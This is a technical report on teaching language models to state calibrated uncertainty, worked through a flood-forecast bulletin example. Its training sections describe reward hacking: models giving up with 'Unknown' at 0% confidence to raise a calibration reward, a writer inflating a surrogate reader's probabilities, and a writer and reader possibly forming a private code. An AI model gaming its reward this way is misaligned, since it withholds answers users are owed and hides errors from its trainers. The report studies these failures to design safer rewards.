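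SelfReflect was less reliable at judging whether a summary states how likely each answer is. It scored summaries with percentages higher than those that only joined the answers with "or" in 80% of cases, and did the same for summaries with probability words in 73%. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers could compare a summary's percentages directly with the samples. The LLM judge's rank correlation with this exact comparison was slightly higher than SelfReflect's on individual questions (0.76 versus 0.65). Averaged over all the questions, both ranked the types of summary perfectly.

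People mostly agreed with the SelfReflect metric. Five raters saw ten sampled answers and two summaries, and chose the summary that described the answers better. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, SelfReflect's agreement with the majority was 0.69, close to the 0.72 among the raters, while the LLM judge's agreement with the majority was 0.52.

The researchers acknowledge that a "summary" that copied out all 50 answers would probably get an excellent score on this metric, so they recommend reporting the length as well.

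### Asking directly, or showing the samples

The 2026 version of the study tested 20 models on 3,000 factual questions. Each model gave a plain answer, generated by always choosing the most probable token. It was also asked to describe all its possible answers, either straight away or after reasoning. In the last condition, "sample and summarise", the model was given 10 or 20 of its own earlier answers to summarise. The table gives SelfReflect scores for seven of the models, the last three of which are reasoning models.

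| Model | Plain answer | Direct request | Direct request, with reasoning | Shown 10 samples | Shown 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B | 96 | – | 105 | 91 | 90 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 96 | – | 108 | 91 | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B | 103 | – | 104 | 90 | 89 |

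When asked directly, most models described their answers no better than a plain answer did, and often worse. Only three small models improved, by one or two points. Reasoning didn't help. With 20 samples in the input, every model except the smallest did better than its plain answer. On a separate set of questions, people who summarised Qwen2.5 72B's samples scored 90, and the model itself scored 88.

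The gains look modest partly because a plain answer is hard to improve on when the model gives the same answer every time, as Qwen2.5 72B did on half of the questions.

The direct descriptions failed because they listed plausible alternatives instead of the answers the model gave. When asked for the year of the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition, Qwen2.5 72B answered 1988 in all ten samples shown in the paper, but its description added that 1986 was possible. For the founding date of Valdivia, a town in Colombia, ten samples gave ten different dates between 1616 and 1886, but the description offered only two, both in 1679, a year that appeared in none of the samples.

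Across all the questions, the same model's answers were consistent 54% of the time and varied otherwise. Its descriptions mentioned several possibilities in about two-thirds of the consistent cases and 85% of the varied ones, so a reader who saw a list of alternatives would learn little about whether the model's answers varied.

Unfaithful descriptions can still be useful. By an LLM judge's count, the correct answer appeared in 71% of plain answers, 74% of descriptions written after reasoning, and 76% of descriptions based on samples. A description that lists more possibilities has more chances to include the right one.

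Sampling adds little time. A plain answer took 1.6 seconds on average, while drawing and summarising 20 samples took 4.5. Using 100 samples instead of 20 improved Qwen2.5 72B's score by only one point on one question set. Giving the models ten more samples and asking them to criticise and revise their summaries didn't consistently help.

The method is weakest when the answers vary widely, as they did on about 5% of the questions in one set, because the summary becomes a long list. Qwen2.5 72B named eleven awards when asked for the highest award in the Boys' Brigade, a youth organisation. A summary such as "One of several badges, but the answers disagree about which" would be easier to read, but it would lose the details that raise the score on the metric.

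All 20 models are open ones from 2024 and 2025, so stronger models may describe themselves better. A model trained on 10,000 good summaries improved on the training questions but barely, if at all, on new ones.

### What this suggests for the river forecast

These experiments used factual questions rather than forecasts, so any lesson for external systems is an inference. The most useful lesson is that a model should be given the distribution it is summarizing. The same models that described their own answers badly when asked directly did much better with samples in the input. A flood service can always supply its 50 runs in the same way, because they are on record. It should still use a program to count the runs, since a good SelfReflect score doesn't show that a model can turn 12 of 50 into 24%.

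The SelfReflect metric is a poor fit for the flood bulletin because it treats every wrong word alike. If the missing word is "3.1", a prediction of "3.2" is scored as just as wrong as "9.7". Extracting the bulletin's figures and comparing them with the data is simpler and more exact. SelfReflect would be more useful for a system whose possible outputs are texts, such as 50 different explanations of why a pump failed.

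A service should also keep the spread among the language model's drafts separate from the spread among the forecast runs. Suppose the model writes 20 drafts from the same river data, and 18 give a 24% chance of flooding while two give 42%. The model sometimes copies the number wrongly. This disagreement provides no information about the river, so the bulletin shouldn't present it as uncertainty in the forecast. If all 20 drafts gave 24%, that wouldn't make the forecast more reliable either, because they all rest on the same 50 runs.

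The editor can treat the split among the 20 answers about the date of the last flood as a warning that the model's answer is unreliable. Reporting the split, "1998 in 13 of 20 answers", would be of little use to readers of a flood bulletin. The date should come from the gauge's records, and if they don't establish it, the bulletin can leave it out.

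## Training a model so that its wording tracks the probabilities

The language model answered "1998" without any sign of doubt, although its other answers varied. Prompts correct this only partly, so researchers have also tried to change the model itself by training it on hedged versions of its own answers, rewarding it for texts that help a reader forecast well, and scoring the confidence it states beside its answer. Nearly all of this work concerns models that answer questions from memory. Part of the training would be easier for flood bulletins, because the right probability is on record.

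### Hedging the model's own answers

The most direct method is Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which Eikema, Ilia and colleagues introduced in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025). It needs no answer key, because the training examples come from the model:

1. Ask the model each question ten times, letting it pick tokens according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one.
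2. Break each answer into separate claims.
3. For each claim, find the share of the other nine answers that don't contradict it.
4. Look up this share in a table of hedges. "Unlikely" covers shares from 20% to 30%, for example, and "likely" covers 55% to 70%.
5. Add the hedge to the claim. In one version, a second language model weaves it into the sentence. In the other, a program puts a stock phrase such as "It is likely" at the end.

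The model then trains further on the hedged answers, a step known as fine-tuning. The editor's 20 answers about the last flood would produce these examples:

| Year | Answers | Agreement among the other 19 | Training sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13 | 12/19 = 63% | "It is likely that the river last flooded in 1998." |
| 2002 | 5 | 4/19 = 21% | "It is unlikely that the river last flooded in 2002." |
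| 1987 | 2 | 1/19 = 5% | "It is impossible that the river last flooded in 1987." |

All 20 sentences go into the training set, so 1998 still makes up 65% of the examples. A model that learns to imitate them should name each year about as often as before. If *f* is the rewriting step and *n*(*y*) is the year that an answer *y* names, then

$$n(f(y)) = n(y)$$

for every answer, and the years have the same distribution before and after. Keeping only the most common answer would have taught the model to say 1998 every time.

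The equation holds for the rewriting, but the trained model only approximates the rewritten examples. Eikema and colleagues also balanced their training data across ten levels of confidence, which may have disturbed the proportions a little, so they compared 20 answers per question from before the training with 20 from after it. The distributions had stayed close. Training with the stock phrases shifted the answers less than just changing the prompt did.

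Training raised the open model OLMo2 13B's score on PopQA, a set of questions about facts such as film directors and birthplaces, from 0.52 to 0.78 on cMFG, the faithfulness score that weights all confidence levels equally. The untrained model scored only 0.58 when prompted to hedge. The gains carried over to two other question sets, where the trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points with the woven-in hedges and by 0.5 to 3.6 with the stock phrases.

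A model that calls everything fifty-fifty can score about 0.75 on cMFG, so a score of 0.78 isn't convincing by itself. The counts of individual hedges are better evidence that the model's wording tracks its confidence. Of its 932 replies on PopQA, about 316 used "impossible", and its confidence was below one half in all but about 13 of these. About 17 replies used "certain", and its confidence was above one half in about 15 of them. Hedges unrelated to confidence couldn't match it this well for both words.

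Those 316 replies also show a problem with the table. One of the trained model's answers reads "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." This wording is supposed to mark a weak guess, but a reader will take it as a denial and may think the model has evidence against Michell. The answer also can't be impossible by the model's own estimate, since the model just gave it. "One guess, with little behind it, is Roger Michell" would express the same confidence without sounding like a denial. The table is easy to change, and an alternative set of hedges scored slightly higher (0.80).

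Making the training data took 15 hours and each round of fine-tuning took about two and a half hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, so the method takes little compute. But it does not correct the model's mistakes. If all the sampled answers give the same wrong year, the training will teach the model to describe that year as certain.

### Rewarding what a reader takes from the text

In 2024, Band and colleagues instead turned their definition of calibrated text, which is based on the forecasts a reader forms from it, into a training method. They tried it on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, so their results are better evidence about the idea than about what current models could achieve.

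The first stage gives the model some ability to express doubt. Llama wrote eight paragraphs on each of 10,000 trivia topics. Claude 2, a stronger model, merged each set of eight into one paragraph and attached a confidence to each claim based on how many of the eight contained it. Llama then trained on the merged paragraphs.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many texts, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded texts more probable. One round works like this:

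1. Llama writes a paragraph on the topic of a trivia question.
2. A small model reads the paragraph and lists every answer to the question that it offers.
3. Another small model gives each listed answer a probability, based only on the paragraph.
4. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that went to the correct answer.

If the paragraph leads to a 60% forecast for the correct answer, the reward is ln 0.6, or −0.51. For a 10% forecast, it is −2.30. The two small models together form a surrogate reader, which Band and colleagues trained to imitate Claude's forecasts. They used a surrogate because paying people or Claude to read several hundred thousand paragraphs would have been far too expensive.

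Llama could exploit this reader, because the reader rates each answer separately and its probabilities need not add up to 100%. A paragraph that got it to give 90% to three different answers would earn a good reward whichever of them was correct. The full reward therefore includes a penalty:

$$R = \ln f_y - \lambda \left| 1 - \sum_{y'} f_{y'} \right| + C$$

Here *f* is the surrogate reader's forecast, *y* is the correct answer, and both λ and *C* are 5. Three answers at 90% add up to 2.7, so the penalty is 5 × 1.7 = 8.5, while the inflated forecast gains only 0.99 over an honest three-way split. In general, multiplying all the probabilities by *Z* gains ln *Z*, which is never more than *Z* − 1, so inflation lowers the score for any λ above 1. The constant *C* doesn't affect which forecast scores best, but Band and colleagues found that it reduced exploitation in practice. They also penalised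 Llama for moving far from how it wrote after the first stage. A surrogate reader is most likely to go wrong on strange texts, so this penalty helps keep its forecasts reliable.

Crowd workers then read paragraphs on about 1,000 trivia questions. For each paragraph, they reported how much confidence the text gave its leading answer and whether that answer was correct. Researchers usually summarise such data as expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight.

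| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct facts, states no confidence | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| First stage only | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The fall from 0.404 overstates the method's benefit, because a text without any confidence statements sounds certain throughout, so its calibration error equals its error rate. The reader-based reward accounts for only the smaller drop from 0.163 to 0.116, and with human readers the margins of error for these two figures overlap slightly. With simulated readers, who answered more than 11,000 questions, the drop was clearer, from 0.166 to 0.108.

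The human test was also easier than ordinary reading. Band and colleagues told the workers to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew, and many of the confidence statements were plain percentages. When five of the 15 workers began to agree less with Claude, the researchers stopped working with them and removed their labels. That may have removed careless work, but it also left a group of readers more like the simulated one.

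A writer trained in this way learns to use probability words as its reader interprets them. To score biographies, Band and colleagues gave Claude a list in which "unlikely" means 15% and "possible" means 30%. If a flood writer trained against a reader with this list and could use only words, it would learn to call a 24% chance "possible", because 30% is closer than 15%. But the average person takes "possible" to mean about 42%, according to Ulmer and colleagues, so their estimate would be further off than if the writer had said "unlikely". A percentage would avoid this problem because every reader interprets it the same way, which may be why Llama came to use so many percentages.

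### Scoring a stated confidence

If the model outputs a number, no surrogate reader has to interpret its wording. Standard training for reasoning models gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, because a wild guess loses no points, and it does not reward honest statements of confidence.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed a small change, which they named RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and the reward is

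$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score. If the answer has a chance *p* of being correct, the expected reward works out as

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The term (*q* − *p*)² penalizes misstated confidence, and *p*² rewards choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose that 1998 has a 65% chance of being right and 2002 has a 25% chance. The average reward is 0.42 for "1998, 65%", 0.30 for "1998, 100%", and only 0.06 for "2002, 25%", even though the last answer states its confidence as accurately as the first.

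### Why some models learn to give up

A badly designed reward for calibration can make a model's answers worse. If the reward is based on the Brier score alone, a model that states its true probability *p* of being correct loses *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is zero when *p* is 1 or 0. On a hard question, the model can't guarantee a correct answer, but it can still get the highest possible reward by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

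*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with different rewards. In one test, the model answered questions from a set of documents after the researchers removed two of the documents at random. The table gives the share of correct answers by difficulty.

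| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier term changes an honest model's expected reward to *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. Giving up gets a reward of zero, so it is the better choice on every question that the model would probably get wrong. With the log score, giving up is better when *p* is below about 65%. The losses in the table are worst on the hard questions, as expected. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero with both rewards. Some replies in these experiments were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

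An "unknown" might be useful to a service when the model has no idea, but these models gave that answer to questions they could have answered correctly nearly half the time. This problem wouldn't show up in their calibration figures. In a toy task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model trained with the log score almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, so its calibration error was 0.00 even though its accuracy was 0%. The version trained with the Brier score had a calibration error of 0.02 and an accuracy of 34.4%.

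Tan and colleagues give the conditions for a reward to be safe. Stating more confidence must raise the reward for a correct answer and lower it for a wrong one, and the honest confidence must have the highest expected reward. This highest expected reward must also rise with the chance of being right, a condition that the doubled Brier term breaks. RLCR meets all of these conditions. But a reward that meets them can still train a model badly. A model trained with one such reward, which mixed features of the Brier and log scores, got 33% on the easier mathematics problems, compared with 53% for a model trained on correctness alone.

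### Several answers with probabilities

RLCR trains a model to give one answer with one confidence, but a summary of a distribution has to cover several outcomes. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, March 2026) extends the method by training a model based on Qwen3 8B to give three different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is one point for each correct answer, minus the average squared error of the three confidences.

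On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, the calibration error for the first diagnosis listed was 0.01, about the same as the 0.02 for ordinary RLCR. The list included more of the acceptable diagnoses than repeated single answers did. But its first diagnosis was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so the single-answer model would be better for a patient who needs one best answer.

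The method had more trouble with questions that have one correct answer and missing documents. Its calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Training could in principle have removed this tendency but didn't. A list that gives 65% to 1998, 25% to 2002 and 10% to 1987 has the same problem, because it leaves no probability for any other year.

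The habit would do less harm in the river example, because "above 4.0 m" and "4.0 m or below" cover every possibility, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. The habit would matter again if the model listed three causes of the flood, or three explanations of an odd sensor reading.

### Sounding less sure about everything

A trained model also has to work on material that differs from its training questions. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained models on mathematics and then tested them on mathematics, general reasoning and factual questions. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

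| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Behavioral Calibration | 66.0% | 0.17 | 51.4% | 0.31 |
| RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

Behavioral Calibration combines the confidence that a model states at different points in its reasoning. RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's own method, adds a second number to RLCR, the model's confidence in its reasoning. The model loses reward for confidence in its reasoning when the answer is wrong, and for any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right.

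These extra penalties make the reward slightly improper, meaning that an honest confidence no longer earns the most. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the best confidence to state is

$$q = \frac{p}{1 + p(1-p)}$$

A model that is right half of the time should then state 40% confidence, so RL-ARC lowers stated confidence a little everywhere. Since most models are overconfident on unfamiliar questions, some of RL-ARC's lead on those questions may come from this shift rather than from better judgement about individual answers.

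The older Qwen2.5 7B reduced its calibration error mostly by learning to sound less sure about everything, which hardly helps a reader decide which answers to trust. On the unfamiliar subjects, the error fell from 0.50 with correctness-only training to 0.20 with RLCR and 0.16 with RL-ARC. But Lee and Lee also measured how often a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, and that rose only from 0.50, which is pure chance, to 0.54 with either method.

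A model that is right 60% of the time could attach "60%" to every answer and have no calibration error. Forecasting a 17% chance of flooding every day has the same problem. Band and colleagues checked for this by plotting confidence against accuracy, and found that their model used a wide range of confidences. Anyone training a summary writer should do the same or evaluate it with a proper score, which doesn't reward a model for resolution it lacks.

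### When the source is an ensemble

With factual questions, the only thing to score against is the correct answer. An ensemble supplies the whole distribution. Let *p* be the system's distribution over the possible outcomes and *q* the forecast that a reader forms from the summary. The log score for outcome *i* is ln *q*ᵢ, and the system gives that outcome a probability of *p*ᵢ, so the expected score is

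$$\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = \sum_i p_i \ln p_i - \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} = -H(p) - \mathrm{KL}(p, q)$$

*H*(*p*) is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the forecast itself is. KL(*p*, *q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The wording of a summary can't change the entropy, so the best a writer can do is reduce the divergence to zero by leaving the reader with exactly the system's probabilities.

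For the river, the entropy is 0.551 nats. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms produce, about 1.44 bits.) If the reader takes "unlikely" to mean 15%, the loss is

$$0.24 \ln\frac{0.24}{0.15} + 0.76 \ln\frac{0.76}{0.85} \approx 0.028 \text{ nats}$$

If the system gives 24% and the reader infers 15%, the Brier loss is (0.24 − 0.15)², or 0.0081. That loss looks negligible, but a reader who makes this mistake leaves the flood barrier in storage. The Brier and log scores differ more for rare events. If the system gives 10% and the reader infers 1%, the gap is still nine points and the Brier loss is still 0.0081, but the log loss is 0.144 nats, five times as large as in the first case. The log score might therefore be preferable where readers may dismiss small risks, with a limit on the penalty so that a single forecast of 0% can't produce a score of minus infinity.

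Scoring against the system's distribution is also much less noisy than scoring against whether the river floods. On a day without a flood, a reader who wrongly inferred 15% gets a better log score than one who correctly inferred 24%. If the system is well calibrated, this happens on 76% of the days with a 24% forecast. Scoring against outcomes would take about 320 such forecasts for the correct reading's average advantage to reach twice its standard error, while scoring against the system's own probabilities takes only one forecast to show the advantage.

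The flood writer also has no incentive to give up. A question-answering model can raise its reward by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong, because its choice changes *p*, but a flood writer can't change the chance that the river passes 4.0 m. The pure Brier and log scores, which failed for the question-answering models, are therefore safe here as long as somebody else chooses the questions. If the writer could choose which events to describe, it might learn to pick near-certain ones, such as the river staying below 10 m.

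### When the system is wrong

Rewards based on outcomes have another problem that more data won't fix. Suppose again that floods follow half of the town's 24% forecasts. A writer rewarded for its readers' accuracy will learn to make them expect 50%. If it faithfully reported 24%, it would lose about 0.158 nats per forecast, nearly six times the loss from the misreading above, so training would push it strongly away from the ensemble's figure.

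The town might even make better decisions with the 50% figure. But the correction would be hidden from the forecasters inside the language model, and the bulletin would still be presented as a description of 50 runs of the river model. If the forecasters later fixed the river model, the language model would keep inflating the river model's figures. It is better to correct the probabilities in a separate step that people can inspect, and then train the language model to report the corrected figure.

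Band and colleagues' method and RLCR both use outcomes, which suits them because the model is its own source and its users want correct answers. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning is closer to what a flood service needs because it never uses the correct answer.

### Training a flood writer

No one seems to have published an example of training a model in this way to report forecast probabilities. Singh and colleagues used rewards to train their weather-writing model, but the rewards did not cover the ensemble's probabilities or spread.

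The nearest case is *LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to describe charts of time series, such as hourly measurements. A second language model, which doesn't change during training, reads the description and the raw values of four series, then tries to pick the series described. It does this four times, with the correct series in a different position each time, and its success rate determines the first model's reward.

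The choice of wrong series matters, because when Zhang and colleagues made them by shuffling or reversing the right one, the second model could pick out the original 72.5% of the time without any description. So they switched to real series of the same length with a similar average, spread, minimum and maximum, so that only a specific description would help. A model with 3 billion parameters trained this way outperformed one with 72 billion. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a program could reconstruct or continue a series from the description alone.

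An identity parade would reward a model for including details in its flood bulletins, but it wouldn't guarantee that the model gave the right probability. If the other three ensembles put the chance of flooding at 5%, 60% and 90%, a bulletin that says 35% would still identify the right ensemble even if that figure were slightly off. The expected log score would fall with any such error.

Putting these pieces together gives a plausible procedure, though it is an inference from work on other tasks:

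1. Collect past ensembles and add artificial ones, so that every count from 0 to 50 flooding runs is well represented. Otherwise, the writer could do well by always giving the usual figure.
2. Have a program calculate the correct figures and insert them into varied bulletins. Fine-tune the writer on these, as Eikema and colleagues did with hedges.
3. Let the writer produce its own bulletins. A reader model that sees only the text then states the chance of passing 3.5 m, 4.0 m and any other level on the town's list.
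4. Reward the writer with the expected log score of these answers against the ensemble, and penalise it for drifting far from its style after step 2.
5. Test the result with reader models that took no part in the training, and with people.

The reader model in step 3 should stay fixed. If both models could change, training might produce a private code in which the writer adds 15 points and the reader subtracts them. Even a fixed reader has quirks that the writer can learn to exploit, so step 5 uses fresh readers. Zhang and colleagues took the same precaution by scoring their descriptions with two models that hadn't supplied the reward.

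Training isn't worth the trouble for a single town, because a template already prints the 24% correctly. It makes more sense for a service that writes free-form text about thousands of places, or about events that nobody listed in advance. Even then, a program should keep checking the figures, since a well-trained model will still occasionally copy one wrongly.

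## Summaries of a state that keeps changing

A model can describe every forecast faithfully and still mislead someone who reads the forecasts in sequence. People who follow a monitor's stream of values need to know the current value and how much it has changed. Describing the change means comparing the current value with an earlier one, and a poor choice of earlier value can hide a large change.

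### Five bulletins, each "little changed"

Suppose the river service now updates its forecast every hour. It keeps the same 50 runs but gives more weight to those that match the latest gauge readings, so the probability no longer has to be a multiple of 2%. At 06:00, the chance that the river will pass 4.0 m by Friday is 18%, the same as an hour earlier. It then rises to 21%, 24%, 27% and 31% over the next four hours. A language model compares each figure with the one before and writes "little changed" in all five bulletins.

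Each step is at most four points, less than the forecast's sampling error, so an editor would approve every one. But the chance has risen by 13 points since 06:00, and at 07:00 it passed 20%, the level at which the town should put up its barrier. The probability word doesn't show the rise either, because the lookup table gives "unlikely" for everything from 10% to 32%.

Whether the 13 points could be noise depends on how the service makes its updates. If it ran 50 fresh simulations every hour, the standard error of the difference between the first and last figures would be

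$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{50} + \frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{50}} \approx 0.085$$

and a rise of 13 points, about one and a half standard errors, could easily be chance. Reweighting the same runs is different. Much of the sampling error is then common to all five figures and cancels out when the service subtracts one from another, so the rise can be better established than the 31% itself.

### Which past value to compare with

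The table shows when four comparison rules would report a change. The first three ignore changes smaller than five points.

| Compare with | 07:00 (21%) | 08:00 (24%) | 09:00 (27%) | 10:00 (31%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The previous hour | no (+3) | no (+3) | no (+3) | no (+4) |
| The figure in the last reported change | no (+3) | yes (+6) | no (+3) | yes (+7) |
| The figure at 06:00 | no (+3) | yes (+6) | yes (+9) | yes (+13) |
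| The 20% action level | yes (crossed) | no | no | no |

Comparing each figure with the previous hour's sets no useful limit on how much change a reader can miss. If *d* is the smallest change worth reporting, *n* bulletins can hide a total change of almost *n* × *d*. If four points is too small to report, the chance of flooding could rise by four points an hour, from 2% to 98% in a day, without the service reporting any change. Comparing with the last reported figure keeps the unreported change below *d* however many bulletins there are, because that figure stays the same until the service reports a change.

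That rule would still have reported the rise an hour after it mattered to the town, so the service should also report every crossing of an action level. With both rules, readers get alerts at 07:00, 08:00 and 10:00.

Someone who opens only the 10:00 bulletin needs a fixed starting point too. The start of the day suits the town, and the last shift change would suit a hospital ward. The bulletin could read:

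> At 10:00, the river has a 31% chance of passing flood level (4.0 m) by Friday. The chance was 18% at 06:00 and rose above 20%, the town's action level, at 07:00.

A crossing rule sends too many alerts when the figure hovers around the level. A sequence of 19%, 21%, 19% and 21% would produce three alerts in three hours. Engineers usually solve this with two levels. For example, the service might report a rise above 20% but not report a fall until the chance drops below 15%. This suits the barrier because most of the money is spent once the crew has put it up. A dip to 19% is no reason to take it down, though the bulletin should still print the 19%.

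The chances being compared also have to refer to the same event. "By Friday" works because the end date is fixed. If each bulletin covered "the next five days", the period would move forward every hour, and the chance could jump just because the period now included Saturday's storm. An upgrade to the river model can also cause a jump, and the bulletin should then name the upgrade as a possible reason.

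All of this is arithmetic, so a program can do it and give the language model the result, including whether the summary may say "little changed".

### Rewriting or editing the last text

A service can have the model write each bulletin afresh from the data or edit the previous one. Writing afresh keeps old mistakes out, but the model may choose different content each time for no reason. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), which is about models that summarise their own working history, notes that a model is not guaranteed to keep the same things from one run to the next. In the river bulletins, the warning about frozen ground could appear at 07:00, vanish at 08:00 and return at 09:00, and a careful reader might conclude that the ground had briefly thawed.

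Editing the existing summary keeps the wording consistent, which makes real changes easier to spot. But a sentence such as "the river is steady" can stay in the text long after it stops being true, because nothing in the new data prompts the model to delete it. Small rewordings also build up over many edits.

The safest approach is probably to write each summary from the current data, in a fixed order, and to give the model a short record of earlier figures with their times, the last reported change, and any warnings still in force. The model then never needs its earlier summaries as input.

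### Missing and stale data

Suppose the gauge stops transmitting after 08:00. A program that reuses the last value will supply 24% again at 09:00 and 10:00, and the model will write "unchanged", although nobody knows whether that is true. A better summary is "At 08:00, the chance was 24%. The gauge has sent no readings since then." The service can set a maximum age for each value, perhaps 90 minutes here, after which the program automatically switches to this wording.

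Silence from a gauge isn't reassuring, because a flood can knock one out.

Partial gaps are harder to notice. In the ordinary forecast, the runs have equal weights and 12 of 50 are above flood level, or 24%. If the next update has the same 12 floods but five of the other runs crash, the share becomes 12 of 45, or 27%. The chance seems to have risen by three points, but only because five runs are missing. Had they finished, the count could have been anything from 12 to 17 out of 50, or 24% to 34%. Writing "12 of the 45 completed runs" at least lets the reader know that some are missing.

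### BabyTalk

The fullest early attempt to turn a stream of readings into text was BabyTalk, a research project on intensive care for newborn babies. Its first system, BT-45, summarised about 45 minutes of physiological signals, along with events such as drug doses and changes to equipment settings. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* describes how it combined signal processing, medical reasoning and text generation, all without a language model:

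1. **Signal analysis** removed false readings, such as those from a loose sensor, and found spikes and trends in the rest.
2. **Interpretation** turned these patterns into medical events, such as a spell of slow heartbeat, and linked related events.
3. **Planning** chose the most important events and put them in order.
4. **Text generation** turned the plan into sentences.

The researchers tested BT-45 away from the ward, on recorded cases. They showed 35 doctors and nurses 24 scenarios, some as graphs, some as text by human experts and some as text by BT-45, and asked which actions they would take. The score, which rewarded appropriate actions and penalised inappropriate ones, averaged 0.39 with the human text, 0.34 with BT-45's text and 0.33 with graphs. Staff therefore did better with the human text than with the graphs they were used to, but only about as well with BT-45's text as with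 the graphs.

BT-45 was worse than the human writers at conveying when things happened and at connecting events into a story. This is a serious weakness when summarizing a stream of data, because the same drop in oxygen means something different before and after a change to the ventilator. Each scenario covered a single window of time, so the experiment didn't test how staff would cope with a series of updates.

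A later system, BT-Nurse, used only the electronic patient record to write parts of the summary that nurses hand over at the end of a shift. *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care* (2012) reports a two-month supervised trial on a ward in Edinburgh. Nurses found 90% of the summaries understandable, 70% accurate and 59% helpful.

### Language models on patient monitoring

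Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, gave language models the same kind of job. The models summarised 100 patient-days of data from the homes of people with dementia, where devices record heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, sleep and movement. A program had already listed the abnormal readings, such as a heart rate below 50 or above 90, and those that stayed abnormal for at least 30 minutes.

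| Input | Models | Abnormalities reported | Sustained ones reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | Four Llama and Gemma models | 0–2% | 0% |
| Statistics and abnormality flags | The same four | 19–37% | 0–60% |
| Plots with thresholds marked | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 100% |

The first two rows use the same models, so they strongly support calculating numbers in code. The last row also uses a much stronger model, so we can't tell from it whether plots are better than statistics. Every score for sustained abnormalities is a multiple of 20%, so there may have been only five of them, which makes the 100% less reliable than it looks.

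The middle row is worrying because the models left out most of the abnormalities even though the input flagged them. The scoring was strict. A summary had to name the measurement and call it abnormal, so "heart rate averaged 96" would not have counted. But a tired nurse might also miss the problem in that sentence. Clarity ratings did not reveal the omissions. An LLM judge rated Llama 3 8B's summaries 4.0 out of 5 for clarity both when they reported none of the abnormalities and when they reported a third.

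The main results don't report a false alarm rate, so a summary that described everything as abnormal would have scored perfectly. A service that copies this test should also count false alarms.

### Do models revise their forecasts?

Reporting a revised probability is a different task from revising it. A service that gives the model yesterday's forecast and this morning's news and asks for a new figure is asking the model to do the revising. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested how six open models do this, using 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. The questions came from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Each model gave a probability before and after seeing the news, and the researchers compared the change with the change in the human forecast.

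The models' forecasts moved the same way as the people's (up, down or not at all) in only 22–35% of cases. Picking one of these three options at random would match a third of the time. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model matched the people in 49% of cases. Giving it every news item since the original forecast, rather than just the latest, lowered that to 44%.

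Part of the poor result may come from the measurement. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a rise of three percentage points. Another method, based on token probabilities, ignored changes below five points. In the river example, it would have classed every hourly step as no change but the whole morning as a rise, which is the same problem as in the bulletins. The program that paired news with questions may also have picked items that had little to do with why people changed their minds. All six models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

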